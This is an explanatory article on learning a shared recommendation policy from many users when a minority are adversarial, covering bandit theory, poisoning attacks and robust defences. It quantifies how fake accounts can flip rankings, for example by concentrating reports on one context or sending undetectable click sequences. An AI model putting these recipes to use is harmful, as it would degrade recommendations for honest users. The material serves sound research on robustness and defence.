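# Learning a shared recommendation policy when a minority of users is corrupted: limits and defences

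## The setting: one policy learned from many users, some of them adversarial

A recommender system chooses which news stories, products, videos or search results to show a person. Many of these systems learn by trial and error. They show an item, record whether the user clicked on it, and adjust their later choices. One user's clicks accumulate slowly, so operators often let a system learn from all users at once, and what the first thousand visitors clicked on shapes what the next visitor sees. This saves each user most of the trial and error, but it also lets a coordinated minority of false accounts influence what everyone else sees.

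In *Coordinated Attacks against Contextual Bandits*, Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022) asked how much feedback a system must collect from each user, when a fixed fraction of users is adversarial, before it can recommend well to the rest. They framed this as a problem about "multitask contextual bandits".

### Bandits, contexts and policies

A bandit problem is one of repeated choice under uncertainty. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. In the basic version, described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), an algorithm chooses one of K actions, called arms, in each round and receives a reward drawn from that arm's fixed distribution. The algorithm does not know the distributions and observes only the reward of the arm it chose. A news site that picks one headline per visitor faces this problem.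 The reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and the site never finds out whether the visitor would have clicked on a different headline.

The algorithm therefore has to use some rounds to try arms that may turn out to be poor (exploration), which leaves fewer rounds for the arm that looks best so far (exploitation). An algorithm can be judged by its regret, which is the reward it loses during learning compared with always choosing the best arm, or only by how good its final choice is. Kwon and colleagues mainly use the second measure, so the relevant quantity is the number of observations needed to make a good final choice.

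The average of n independent rewards with variance at most 1 typically misses the true mean by no more than about 1/√n, so an estimate within ε takes about 1/ε² observations, and halving ε quadruples that number. No procedure can improve on this rate in the worst case. Slivkins proves that telling a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability (1+ε)/2, with 99% reliability in either case, takes more than 1/(4ε²) flips, and that finding the best of K arms can take on the order of K/ε² rounds.

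In a contextual bandit, the algorithm also sees a context before each choice. The context is the situation a user arrives in, such as a search keyword, and the actions are the items the system can recommend. An item that suits one keyword may be useless for another, so the algorithm looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an item to every context. With S contexts and A items, the unknowns form a table of S rows and A columns, where the entry μ(s,a) is the mean reward of item a in context s. The best policy picks the item with the largest entry in each row.

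*Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this general type at the American retailer Target, where it orders the recommendation carousels on product pages. It picks 7 of 18 possible carousels for each visit, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. One model learns from all visitors and is updated daily. In a live test of almost two weeks, it raised the website's click-through rate by 4.9% over a fixed ordering. Target's model predicts rewards from features such as product category and price, so clicks on one sofa page also inform its predictions for other sofa pages. The table of Kwon and colleagues has no features, so the system has to learn each of the SA entries only from observations of that entry.

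### One task per user

In a multitask bandit, an algorithm works on several bandit problems at once and can use what it learns in one to help with the others. In recommendation, each user is a task, and sharing is useful because each user provides little data. *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (Lebedeva, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender that ran for 25 days in a university quiz campaign with 713 registered participants. New participants had no history from the current campaign, and the system could not show anyone the same question twice. It also waited for ten answers from a participant before it started updating their estimated membership in groups of similar users. The recommender therefore started each participant from preferences learned on earlier cohorts, and the paper reports that this improved the early recommendations.

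How much can carry over between tasks depends on how alike they are, and papers differ in what they assume about this. *Co-Exploration and Co-Exploitation via Shared Structure in Multi-Task Bandits* (Mukherjee, Lebedeva and colleagues, 2025) assumes that every user has their own mean rewards, which depend on traits the system observes only in part. For example, two people in the same age group may need different diets because their metabolisms differ. *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (Lu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the tasks share a representation, a function that compresses each pair of context and action into a few numbers, and that each task weighs those numbers differently.

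Kwon and colleagues assume more than either, namely that all honest users share the same table μ(s,a). Two honest users who type the same keyword therefore have the same average response to the same item, although their individual clicks still vary by chance. This is a simplification, and one can relax it to tastes that are merely similar. It makes honest users interchangeable, so the remaining difficulty comes from the adversarial ones.

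### The model and the goal

There are L users, each with a fixed identifier. At least (1−α)L of them are honest, where the corrupted share α is below 1/2. The system sees each arriving user's identifier but is not told whether that user is honest or adversarial. The bound is 1/2 because, if half the users were adversarial, they could behave exactly as honest users with a different table would, and the system could not tell which half to serve, however much data it had.

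At each step one user arrives. Each honest user has a context s drawn at random from the same distribution ν. The system chooses an item a, and the user returns a reward with mean μ(s,a). The means lie between −1 and 1, and the variance of the reward is at most 1. Kwon and colleagues assume nothing else about the noise in their defences, so clicks and star ratings both fit the setting once suitably scaled. The system does not know ν or μ at the start.

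None of this binds an adversarial user, who may arrive in any context and report any real number as the reward. Adversarial users know the algorithm, the honest users' true mean rewards and the whole history of interactions, and they can coordinate on the strength of it. Few real attackers know that much. The advantage of granting it is that a guarantee against such an opponent also holds against every weaker one. That includes people who mean no harm and simply have unusual tastes, whom the model counts in α as well. (The textbook term "adversarial bandit" refers to something else, a problem in which an adversary may set the rewards in every round. Here the rewards of honest users remain ordinary random draws.)

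Users may arrive in any order, but once L steps have passed, the most frequent user may have interacted at most c_L times as often as the least frequent one, where c_L is a constant. Kwon and colleagues set c_L to 1 in their formulas, because a larger value only multiplies the number of interactions needed while the system waits for its slowest user. Without this restriction, a few very active accounts could supply most of the data. Activity on real platforms is very uneven, so an operator would have to approximate the assumption, for instance by using only the first N interactions of each account and excluding accounts that never reach N. If false accounts are more active than genuine ones, this exclusion raises the corrupted share of the remaining accounts.

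The value of a policy π is its average reward for honest users,

V(π) = Σ_s ν(s) · μ(s, π(s)),

and V* is the highest value any policy can reach. The algorithm succeeds if the policy it returns has a value of at least V* − ε, and it must do so with probability at least 1−δ. Learning theorists call this a PAC guarantee, for "probably approximately correct". The cost is N, the number of interactions per user before the system fixes its policy. If T is the total number of steps, N = T/L.

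Because ε is an average over contexts, a policy's quality can vary between them. With ten equally frequent contexts and ε = 0.05, a policy that is perfect in nine of them may lose as much as 0.5 in the tenth.

Kwon and colleagues consider only the case where ε is smaller than α, and remark that otherwise one can ignore the adversaries. This is easiest to see when rewards have a bounded range, as clicks do, and the system shows items at random while it learns. Adversarial users then supply roughly a share α of the interactions, and the policy learned from the pooled data is worse than the best policy by at most order α, plus the ordinary sampling error. Pooling is therefore enough for an operator who can accept a loss of that size, but it does not guarantee a smaller one, however much data comes in.

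### The cost of learning alone and the cost of pooling

The running example has ten equally frequent contexts and ten items. Kwon and colleagues start with the same numbers of contexts and items in their synthetic experiments.

| Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| S | number of contexts | 10 |
| A | number of items | 10 |
| L | number of users | 10,000 |
| α | corrupted share of users | 0.1 (1,000 users) |
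| ε | tolerated loss per recommendation | 0.05 |
| N | interactions per user | the cost to determine |

Suppose first that the system treats every user separately. It needs about 1/ε² = 400 observations for each entry of the table, and the table has SA = 100 entries, so up to constants

N ≈ SA/ε² = 40,000.

At twenty recommendations a day, this takes more than five years. However, false reports from other accounts cannot affect an honest user's policy, because it depends only on that user's own record. Learning is therefore always possible in this model, and a defence is worth having only if it makes learning faster than this.

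Now suppose instead that every user is honest and the system pools, which means that it treats all feedback as if it came from one person. An observation from one user is then as good as an observation from another, and the same 40,000 interactions suffice for the whole population. Spread over L users, as Kwon and colleagues put it in the slides for their conference talk, the cost is

N ≈ SA/(Lε²) = 4.

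Sharing reduces N by a factor of L, here 10,000, compared with learning for each user alone. The paper's abstract states that without adversaries each user needs 1/ε² interactions, which is the same formula with L = SA users. In the example, that would be 100 users with 400 interactions each. All these figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so they are only orders of magnitude.

A user with four interactions provides data on at most 4 of the 100 entries. That is far too little to support a recommendation policy, so the system has to pool thousands of records. Pooling lets it learn from only a few interactions per user, but with so few, it has too little data on any individual to check a suspicious report against. When 1,000 of the 10,000 users are adversarial, their reports enter the pooled averages along with everyone else's. The range that matters to a designer therefore runs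 from 4 interactions per user, which is practical to collect but unsafe, to 40,000, which is safe but useless for most purposes.

### What the identifier adds

An older line of work on corrupted bandits does not use user identifiers. It assumes an adversary who can alter the reward in any round, up to a total budget. Kwon and colleagues point out that little can be done in that model once the budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as corruption does when a fixed share of users is adversarial. The multi-user setting is still better than the older model, because an adversarial user can corrupt only their own record.

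The running example shows the difference between corrupting interactions anywhere in the data and corrupting only those of particular users. At N = 4 the system collects 40,000 interactions, about 400 for each entry of the table, and 4,000 of them come from adversarial users. An adversary who could alter any 4,000 interactions could overwrite all 400 observations of the best item in each of the ten contexts, leaving no honest evidence about the best items. When the same 4,000 false reports must come from 1,000 particular accounts, the other 9,000 users' records remain intact. With items shown at random, those records still hold about 360 honest observations of every entry. The honest observations are not labelled, but all the reports under one identifier can be trusted or rejected together, and at most one identifier in ten is bad. The defences of Kwon and colleagues rely on these two facts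 and do not need to identify the adversarial users.

For some systems, the assumption of an identifier is the hardest to meet. Rath and colleagues tested Target's system on pages that people reach from search engines and social media, where most visitors are not logged in. The model uses a few signals about whether the same visitor viewed or bought a product in the past 14 days, so it can recognise some returning visitors. But if visitors can avoid being recognised whenever they like, one attacker can pass for many users. This is less of a problem for Target's app, whose users typically log in.

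Even a login identifies an account rather than a person. In the model, someone who controls 1,000 accounts counts as 1,000 adversarial users, and α is the share of accounts that are false, whoever controls them. α depends on how hard it is to open an account and keep it as active as a genuine one, but the model takes α as given.

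## How a minority misleads a learner that pools all feedback

Pooling can fail with only two items and a single context. Suppose that honest users click on the worse item in 50% of cases and on the better one in 55%. One user in ten is adversarial, always clicks on the worse item and never clicks on the better one. The system shows both items equally often to everyone and averages all the clicks:

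- worse item: 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55
- better item: 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.495

The worse item now appears better by 0.055, when its true value is 0.05 lower, so the system recommends it to everyone.

### Which differences a minority can reverse

Honest users supply a share 1−α of the data, so a true gap of Δ between two items adds (1−α)Δ to the pooled gap. Adversarial users who report 1 for the worse item and 0 for the better one add α in the opposite direction. With enough data, the order flips whenever α exceeds (1−α)Δ, which is the same as

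Δ < α/(1−α).

No other pattern of clicks moves the two averages further apart. With α = 0.1, adversarial users can reverse any gap below 0.11, so honest users can lose up to 0.11 clicks per recommendation, more than twice the 0.05 allowed in the running example. To reverse a gap of Δ, an attacker needs to control a share Δ/(1+Δ) of users. For a gap of 0.05, that is just under 4.8%, or 477 accounts out of 10,000.

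Adding users does not help if the corrupted share stays the same. With 100 observations of each item, the pooled averages put the worse item ahead about three times in four. With 10,000 observations of each, they do so almost every time. Extra data reduces the random error but not the bias, so confidence intervals narrow around the wrong value. Adding users does help against an attacker who cannot open more accounts, because 1,000 false accounts are 10% of 10,000 users but only 1% of 100,000.

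The damage can outlast the attack. Suppose the system settles on the worse item and stops showing the better one, and the false accounts then stop sending feedback. New honest feedback lowers the worse item's average from 0.55 towards 0.50, but the better item's average stays at 0.495 because nobody sees it any more, so the ranking stays wrong. A system that keeps showing the better item to some visitors will eventually correct the ranking.

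The attack works even without conspicuous accounts that always click on one item and never on another. If the adversarial users click on the worse item 75% of the time and on the better one 25% of the time, the pooled click rates are 0.525 for the worse item and 0.52 for the better one, so the worse item still ranks higher. With four interactions per user, as in the running example, honest users often produce the same records by chance. No defence can detect more careful versions of this attack.

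Kwon and colleagues state that a small constant share of adversarial users can easily manipulate even state-of-the-art contextual bandit algorithms if the algorithms ignore user identifiers. These algorithms explore differently, but they all estimate rewards from the pooled record, which the adversarial users have biased.

### Unlimited ratings and false contexts

A false click report can only be 0 or 1, which limits its effect. Without such a limit, one report can outweigh hundreds of honest ones, so a single account can do what would take hundreds of accounts with clicks. In the running example, with about 400 observations per table entry at N = 4, a single report of −1,000 lowers an entry's average by about 2.5, more than the whole range of honest means. One report of −25 is typically enough to reverse a gap of 0.05.

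An operator can clip every report to a fixed range. The earlier formula then applies, multiplied by the width of the range. On a scale from one to five stars the width is 4, so 10% of users can reverse a gap of up to 0.44 stars. Clipping is less suitable for rewards with no natural maximum, such as money spent or minutes watched, because it also reduces genuine large values and can put the wrong item ahead without any attack.

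Adversarial users can also choose which context they report. If all 1,000 false accounts in the running example always claim the same one of the ten contexts, honest users supply 9% of all interactions in that context and adversarial users supply 10%. The attackers are a tenth of all users but a majority in that context, and they can reverse any gap there. For a context with a share ν(s) of honest arrivals, the condition becomes

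Δ < α/((1−α)ν(s)).

| Corrupted share α | Reversible gap in click rate, reports spread over all contexts | The same in stars (1 to 5) | Reversible gap in click rate, all reports in one context with ν(s) = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.44 | any |
| 20% | 0.25 | 1.00 | any |

Concentrating the reports on one context shifts the whole loss onto that context's users. It does not increase the average loss over all contexts, which is still at most α/(1−α). A seller who cares about a single search keyword would use false accounts in this way, and an operator who monitors only the average might not notice.

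False contexts also distort how common each context looks. If honest users type a certain keyword once in a thousand visits and all the false accounts claim it, it appears in about 10% of the records. A system that puts most effort into its most frequent contexts would then put much of that effort into a keyword that honest users rarely type. Attackers can do much less to make a context look rare, because honest visits stay in the record. A context's share of the records is always at least 1−α times its true share.

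### Attacks from inside the system

Much of the published work on attacking bandit algorithms assumes that the attacker can interfere with honest users' feedback, so its results do not carry over directly to an attacker who controls only their own accounts.

*Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) studies an attack on a news site that collects clicks during the day and updates its policy at night. Before the update, the attacker breaks into the site's servers, reads the whole log and changes some of the recorded rewards. The site describes each visitor by a vector of features and fits, for every article, a linear function that predicts the reward from these features. It then shows the article with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the predicted reward plus a bonus that is larger when the site has little relevant data on the article. The attacker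 chooses one visitor profile and one article, and computes the smallest change to the log that makes the site show this article to visitors with that profile. Because the predictions are linear in the recorded rewards, this is a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

They tried this on a log of the Yahoo! front page from a morning in May 2009, with 20 articles and 8,000 visits as training data. Three attacks each targeted one visitor profile: the most common in the test data, one of medium frequency, and the rarest. Each attack promoted the article that the algorithm ranked lowest for that profile. All three succeeded, by changing 82, 9 and 19 records respectively from no click on the target article to a click. That was at most about 1% of the log. The attacks on the most common and the rarest profiles also changed the chosen article for about half of all test visits,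 which an operator would probably notice. The attack on the medium-frequency profile changed it for 7.5%.

The 1% figure understates how many visits an attacker would need to get the same result with false accounts. If the visits in the log were spread evenly over the articles, each article had about 400, so the 82 changed records were about a fifth of the target article's data. The attacker also chose those records after seeing the whole log, whereas a false account cannot choose which article it sees. If the target were shown on one visit in twenty, false accounts would need about 1,640 visits to get 82 chances to click on it, and the records of honest visitors who did not click on it would remain in the log.

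Ma and colleagues also prove that, when rewards can take any value, such an attack can fail only for profiles where the log has no information about the target article and at least one rival. A longer log therefore tends to leave fewer profiles safe from the attack.

Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, studied systems without contexts. One of their attackers sits between the users and the algorithm, sees which item the algorithm has chosen, and can change the reward before the algorithm receives it. This attacker leaves the target item's rewards unchanged, but whenever the algorithm tries another item, it subtracts enough from the reward to make that item look worse than the target. The attacker does not know the true mean rewards, but can estimate them from the unaltered rewards and add a safety margin.

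The attacker needs to interfere only rarely because good bandit algorithms seldom try items once they look inferior. An algorithm whose regret grows like log T, where T is the number of rounds, tries such items only about log T times. The attacker therefore has to interfere only about that often, and the target item gets almost all the remaining rounds. Liu and Shroff prove this for every algorithm with logarithmic regret, and the attacker need not know which one the system uses. Beyond the proof, their only evidence is from simulations, including one with two items and 100,000 rounds. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) extends reward attacks to linear models with contexts and guarantees that they work against any algorithm whose average regret goes to zero, provided that rewards are bounded.

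An attacker can succeed without altering the rewards. *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2021) describes an attacker who intercepts the system's choice of item before it reaches the user and can swap it for another. If the system has chosen the target, the attacker does nothing. Otherwise, the attacker randomly shows the user either the target or the worst item for that context, with the odds set so that the average reward is somewhat below the target's. The system credits this reward to the item it chose. After enough rounds, every other item looks slightly worse than the target in every context. The method requires that the target is never the worst item.

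Liu and Lai ran a million simulated rounds with ten items, using synthetic data and two public collections of joke and film ratings. Three algorithms chose the target in 82.5% to 98.2% of rounds under attack, and in at most 1.8% without the attack. Liu and Lai also prove that, against the widely used upper-confidence-bound algorithm LinUCB, the number of swaps grows only like log² T if the attacker knows the mean rewards, and like log³ T if the attacker must estimate them.

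An attacker who owns false accounts is much weaker than any of these attackers, because the honest users' responses stay in the record. If the false reports have the same range as clicks and come from the same mix of contexts as honest users' reports, this attacker cannot reverse gaps above α/(1−α), whereas Liu and Shroff's attacker can reverse any gap. Operators can protect their servers and network connections with ordinary security measures, but these do not stop false accounts, which send their reports through the same channel as everyone else.

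For the same reason, these experiments give little evidence of how often false accounts manipulate real recommenders. They used an old log, rating collections and simulations, and the attackers had inside access. Kwon and colleagues call the manipulation of recommenders "well documented" and cite literature from 2002 onwards. Liu and Lai give the example of a restaurant that wants more exposure. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (Liu, Wang and Fang, 2025) gives the example of competitors who post fake reviews. Neither example includes a measurement of how much such attacks change what a live system recommends.

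### Defences against a limited amount of corruption

Older work on corrupted bandits offers defences against an attacker with a limited budget. Let c_t be the amount by which the attacker changes the reward in round t. The corruption level C is the sum of |c_t| over all T rounds. These defences aim for regret that grows slowly in T and in proportion to C.

For linear models with d features, an algorithm that He and colleagues published in 2022 has a regret of order

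d√T + dC,

up to logarithmic factors, according to the comparison in Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*. The term d√T is the usual cost of learning and dC is the cost of the corruption. If C stays fixed while T grows, the average loss per round goes to zero.

Tani and Futami's algorithm, one such defence, compares each reward with the model's prediction and updates the model according to the error. Small errors count quadratically, as in ordinary least squares, and large ones only linearly, so an extreme report has limited influence. The algorithm also gives less weight to reports from situations in which it has little data, because there are few honest reports there to offset a false one. It reduces this weight more when the assumed value of C is larger.

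Their algorithm has the same order of regret as He and colleagues' algorithm when the noise has bounded variance. It also handles heavy-tailed noise with infinite variance, though with a weaker bound, and its computing time per round does not grow with the length of the history. In simulations of 5,000 rounds with C = 0 or C = 100, it matched an earlier robust algorithm's regret under finite-variance noise and ran several orders of magnitude faster. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) extends beyond linear models with a framework for general reward functions, and one of the framework's several variants handles reward corruption.

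These guarantees are compatible with Liu and Shroff's result that an attacker can take over any algorithm with logarithmic regret by altering the feedback by a total of order log T. Liu and Shroff attribute the difference between their result and the robust algorithms of their time to what the attacker knows, because those algorithms assumed an attacker who acts before the system chooses an item. Tani and Futami's guarantee holds even though their attacker sees the choice, because their algorithm does not promise logarithmic regret. To withstand a total corruption of C, an algorithm has to keep trying items that look inferior until falsifying the feedback from all these trials would take more than C. This extra exploration adds a lot of regret if there is no attacker.

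The operator also has to decide in advance how much corruption to expect. Tani and Futami say their algorithm needs no prior knowledge of the corruption level C, but when C is unknown, the operator has to supply an upper bound on it. The regret then grows with this bound instead of the true C, and the guarantee no longer holds if C exceeds the bound.

All this is of little use when a fixed share of users is adversarial. If these users supply a share α of the interactions and each report can be wrong by up to 1, C can be as large as αT. Dividing the bound by T gives an average loss of order

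d/√T + dα.

More data shrinks only the first term. In the running example, the table of 100 entries is a linear model with one feature for each combination of context and item, so d = 100 and dα = 10. No system can lose more than one click per recommendation, so the bound is uninformative in this example.

A better algorithm within the same model could not solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Lykouris and colleagues that every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least order C. Roughly, the attacker can hide the best item's advantage for about C rounds, during which the algorithm cannot tell which item is best. With C = αT, the unavoidable loss per recommendation is of order α, no better than plain pooling achieves with bounded rewards.

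The corruption these algorithms tolerate is easier to judge as a number of false accounts. Tani and Futami note that corruption up to order √T leaves the growth rate of the regret unchanged. With 10,000 users and four interactions each, T is 40,000 and √T is 200. Ignoring constants, the algorithms then tolerate 200 completely false reports, which 50 accounts can supply. At 400 interactions per user, √T is 2,000, and five accounts can supply that many reports. With L users and N interactions per user, the algorithms tolerate √(L/N) false accounts, so they tolerate fewer the longer the system learns from each user.

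## How much data any defence needs

Pooling fails because it ignores which user sent each report. A method that uses the identifiers can do better, but every method fails below a certain number of interactions per user, however many users take part. With so few interactions, the adversarial users can make two different honest populations produce the same data, so the system cannot determine which one it is serving.

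### One interaction per user

Suppose the system shows one item once to each user, and one user in ten is adversarial. If honest users click with probability 5/9 and adversarial users never click, the overall click rate is 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5. If honest users click with probability 4/9 and adversarial users always click, the overall rate is 0.9 × 4/9 + 0.1 = 0.5. The system therefore cannot distinguish the two cases from the click rate. Adding users only makes the estimate of that rate more precise, and user identifiers do not help because each appears only once.

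Adversarial users can use the same trick to hide which of two items is better. Suppose honest users click on one item at a rate of 0.556 and on the other at 0.444, while adversarial users click only on the worse one. Both items then have an observed click rate of 0.5, and this would still be true if the honest click rates were swapped. A system that picks one item for everybody will therefore pick the wrong one at least half the time in at least one of the two arrangements. When it does, honest users lose 0.111 clicks per recommendation. Showing each item to half of the visitors reduces the loss to 0.056 in both arrangements, which is still more than the 0.05 tolerated in the running example.

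The gap of 0.111 is α/(1−α), the same limit as for pooling. So with one interaction per user, no method can guarantee the right order for a pair of items that pooling might get wrong.

*Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives an even simpler example, in which a fraction α of users is adversarial. If honest users never click on an item, adversarial users can click on it every time and produce an overall click rate of α. If honest users click at rate α, adversarial users can produce the same overall rate by imitating them. With α = 0.1, the system therefore cannot distinguish an item that nobody wants from one that interests a tenth of its visitors.

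Both examples follow from a general rule about total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a single click, this distance is the difference between the two click rates. According to *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015), if a share α of the data is arbitrary, no test can distinguish two distributions whose total-variation distance is α/(1−α) or less. The rule applies whether a data point is one click or everything a user did in N interactions.

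For a gap slightly above the limit, the system can tell the two rates apart with enough users, but the number it needs can be very sensitive to α. With honest click rates of 0.44 and 0.56 and α = 0.1, the best attack brings the overall rates to 0.496 and 0.504, and the system needs about 1/0.008², or 16,000, users to distinguish them. At α = 0.107, the difference shrinks to 0.00016, and the system needs nearly 40 million users. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, prove that such jumps can occur in all three standard models of corrupted data. In their examples, a change that is tiny compared with α raises the required number of data points by more than any constant factor.

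### Several interactions per user

More interactions make the adversarial users' task harder, because they must now match the whole distribution of user records as well as the average. Qiao and Valiant (2017) worked out how much harder in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*. Their motivating example is a phone keyboard that learns from millions of people which word to suggest. Each person types far too little for the keyboard to learn from them alone, and an organised group might try to plant suggestions. Qiao and Valiant compare this to the "Google bombing" campaign that, by 2006, had made George W. Bush's biography the top result for "miserable failure".

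In their model, each person supplies a batch of N samples, and a share α of the batches can contain anything. For clicks, they prove that the honest rates

(1 − α/√(2N))/2 and (1 + α/√(2N))/2

remain indistinguishable even with infinitely many batches. With α = 0.1 and N = 100, these are 0.4965 and 0.5035. Jain and Orlitsky call the resulting limit on accuracy the "adversarial batch lower bound".

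The proof constructs the false batches explicitly. For every possible record of N clicks and non-clicks, it takes the larger of the record's two probabilities under the two honest rates. These values sum to 1 + D, where D is the total-variation distance between the two distributions of records, so dividing each by 1 + D gives a proper distribution, the target. Under either rate, honest users supply 1−α times their own distribution, and adversarial users supply the rest of the target. This works as long as the honest contribution nowhere exceeds the target, since adversarial users can add records but cannot remove any. The condition is (1−α)(1+D) ≤ 1, or equivalently D ≤ α/(1−α).

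Three interactions per user are enough to illustrate such an attack. At α = 0.1, adversarial users can make an honest click rate of 0.463 indistinguishable from one of 0.537. An exact calculation shows that this is the widest such pair centred on one half. If the true rate is 0.537, the records are as follows.

| Clicks in three interactions | Honest users | Adversarial users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
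| 0 | 9.9% | 50.2% | 13.9% |
| 1 | 34.5% | 49.8% | 36.1% |
| 2 | 40.1% | 0% | 36.1% |
| 3 | 15.5% | 0% | 13.9% |

If the true rate is 0.463, adversarial users do the reverse. About half report two clicks and the rest three, and the last column stays the same. No single adversarial user looks suspicious, because 44% of honest users in the table also click once or not at all.

### Why the hidden gap shrinks with the square root of N

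An honest user's click rate over N interactions varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√N) when the true rate is near one half. A change of d in the true rate shifts the histogram of honest users' click rates by d. When d is small compared with 1/√N, the old and new histograms overlap almost completely, and they differ by a share of users of order d√N. Adversarial users can hide a difference of about α between the histograms, so they can hide a change in the true rate of order α/√N.

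Qiao and Valiant make this precise with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how different two distributions are. The divergence for N independent interactions is N times the divergence for one. By Pinsker's inequality, the total-variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence. If two click rates differ by d and lie symmetrically around one half, the distance between the records is therefore at most d√(2N). They also prove that the distance is at least d√N/15 when d is below 1/(15√N). The distance therefore grows like √N, so no attack can hide a gap of a larger order than α/√N.

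Jain and Orlitsky describe the same limit from the defender's side. A system can identify and discard adversarial users whose averages lie many multiples of 1/√N away from everyone else's. Those who stay within a few multiples of 1/√N escape detection, but they make up only a share α of users, so they move the overall average by only about α/√N.

Qiao and Valiant's formula is somewhat cautious. The last column below comes from computing the total-variation distance exactly.

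| Interactions per user N | Hidden gap by the formula, α = 0.1 | Hidden gap, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.074 |
| 25 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 0.0071 | 0.0140 |
| 400 | 0.0035 | 0.0070 |

Solving the relation for N shows that detecting a gap of size ε requires N of order α²/ε², however many users are added. A user learning alone needs about 1/ε² interactions per item, so with α = 0.1, sharing could reduce that number by at most a factor of about 100.

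Methods for estimating a distribution come close to this limit. Qiao and Valiant's own estimator has an error of the same order when α is below 1/900. Jain and Orlitsky's estimator runs in polynomial time and has a guarantee for α up to 0.4, with an error larger than the limit by only a factor of √log(1/α).

### Hiding the best item

Unlike an estimator, a recommender does not need to know any click rate accurately if it can find the best item, and it chooses which items to show to whom. A limit for recommenders must therefore hold for every way of choosing items. Kwon and colleagues derive such a limit by comparing two imaginary systems, first with a single context and two items.

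In the random system, every user clicks on either item with probability 1/2, and no user is adversarial. A secret coin toss decides which of the two items is labelled "best", but the label has no effect.

In the hidden-item system, the labelled item really is better. Honest users click on it with probability 1/2 + ε and on the other item with probability 1/2. Each user is independently adversarial with probability α. Adversarial users also click on the other item with probability 1/2. For the labelled item, each adversarial user draws a sequence of n clicks and non-clicks in advance and reports the next entry whenever the system shows that item.

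The sequence has to make up for the honest users' extra clicks. For the average to come out at one half, adversarial users have to click on the best item at a rate of about 1/2 − ε(1−α)/α. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this is 41%. Getting the average right is not enough, though, because the system knows which clicks belong to the same user and can look at whole records. The adversarial users therefore draw each sequence e with a probability proportional to

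2⁻ⁿ − (1−α) · P(e),

where 2⁻ⁿ is the probability that n tosses of a fair coin produce e, and P(e) is the probability that an honest user produces it. Honest and adversarial records added together then look like tosses of a fair coin.

This fails for any record where the expression is negative. An honest user is (1+2ε)ⁿ times as likely as a fair coin to produce a record of nothing but clicks. Once that ratio exceeds 1/(1−α), honest users alone produce the record too often, and the adversarial users can do nothing about it. (Qiao and Valiant avoid this difficulty by having adversarial users in both of the cases they compare. The random system has none.)

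Kwon and colleagues solve the problem by having the adversarial users draw only sequences in which clicks outnumber non-clicks by at most 4√(n log L), where log is the natural logarithm. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random variables, a fair coin produces a larger surplus with probability at most 1/L⁸, so such a surplus almost never occurs even among L users.

For the sequences that remain, the length n has to be small enough. Suppose that

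n ≤ 0.01 · α²/(ε² log L).

The surplus of clicks, t, then satisfies εt ≤ 0.4α. An honest user is at most (1+2ε)ᵗ times as likely as a fair coin to produce the sequence, and this is at most e^(0.8α), which is less than 1/(1−α). The expression is therefore positive for every remaining sequence, so the distribution that the adversarial users need exists. This is the core of the paper's Lemma 4.2, which states that if one does not know whether a user is honest, the user's record of n responses to the best item is within a total-variation distance of 1/L⁴ of n fair coin tosses. For all L users together, the distance is at most 1/L³, which is one in a trillion for 10,000 users.

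The last step is an argument by contradiction, a standard technique known as Le Cam's two-point method. Suppose some algorithm finds the best item in the hidden-item system with probability 2/3, using at most n interactions per user. An experimenter who knows the secret label could then use the algorithm to find out which system is running. If the algorithm returns the labelled item, the experimenter guesses "hidden-item", and otherwise "random". In the random system, the algorithm returns the labelled item only half the time, because the label is unrelated to the data. If both systems are equally likely at the start, the experimenter is right with probability

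1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 7/12.

But the two systems produce almost identical data, so nobody can guess which one produced the data with a probability of being right noticeably above 1/2. The algorithm therefore cannot exist, and N must be at least of order α²/ε², up to a factor of log L.

The attack only stops the system from finding the best item, without promoting any particular one. Honest users lose ε whenever they see the worse item. The attack is undetectable because the data look the same as data from a population with no adversarial users and no preferences. Clipping extreme reports does not help, because the adversarial users send only ordinary clicks and non-clicks.

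This attack uses little of the knowledge that adversarial users have in the model. They need to know α, ε and which item is best, but each draws a sequence alone, without needing to see anyone else's record. For the related problem of telling two distributions apart, Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that seeing all the data before acting helps attackers no more, up to constant factors, than a slightly larger α would.

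### More contexts and more items

With S contexts and A items, the limit rises by a factor of about min(S,A). Each context now has its own best item, drawn at random. The adversarial users read from their sequences whenever the system shows them the best item for their context. Until some user has seen best items more than n times in total, the data look like those of the random system and give no information about which items are best, so the system can only guess. The limit therefore depends on how long blind guessing takes to produce n correct recommendations for the same user.

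If there are many more contexts than items, a user rarely returns to the same context, so nearly every interaction is a new guess. With A items, one guess in A is right on average, so the system needs about A·n interactions with that user to make n correct recommendations.

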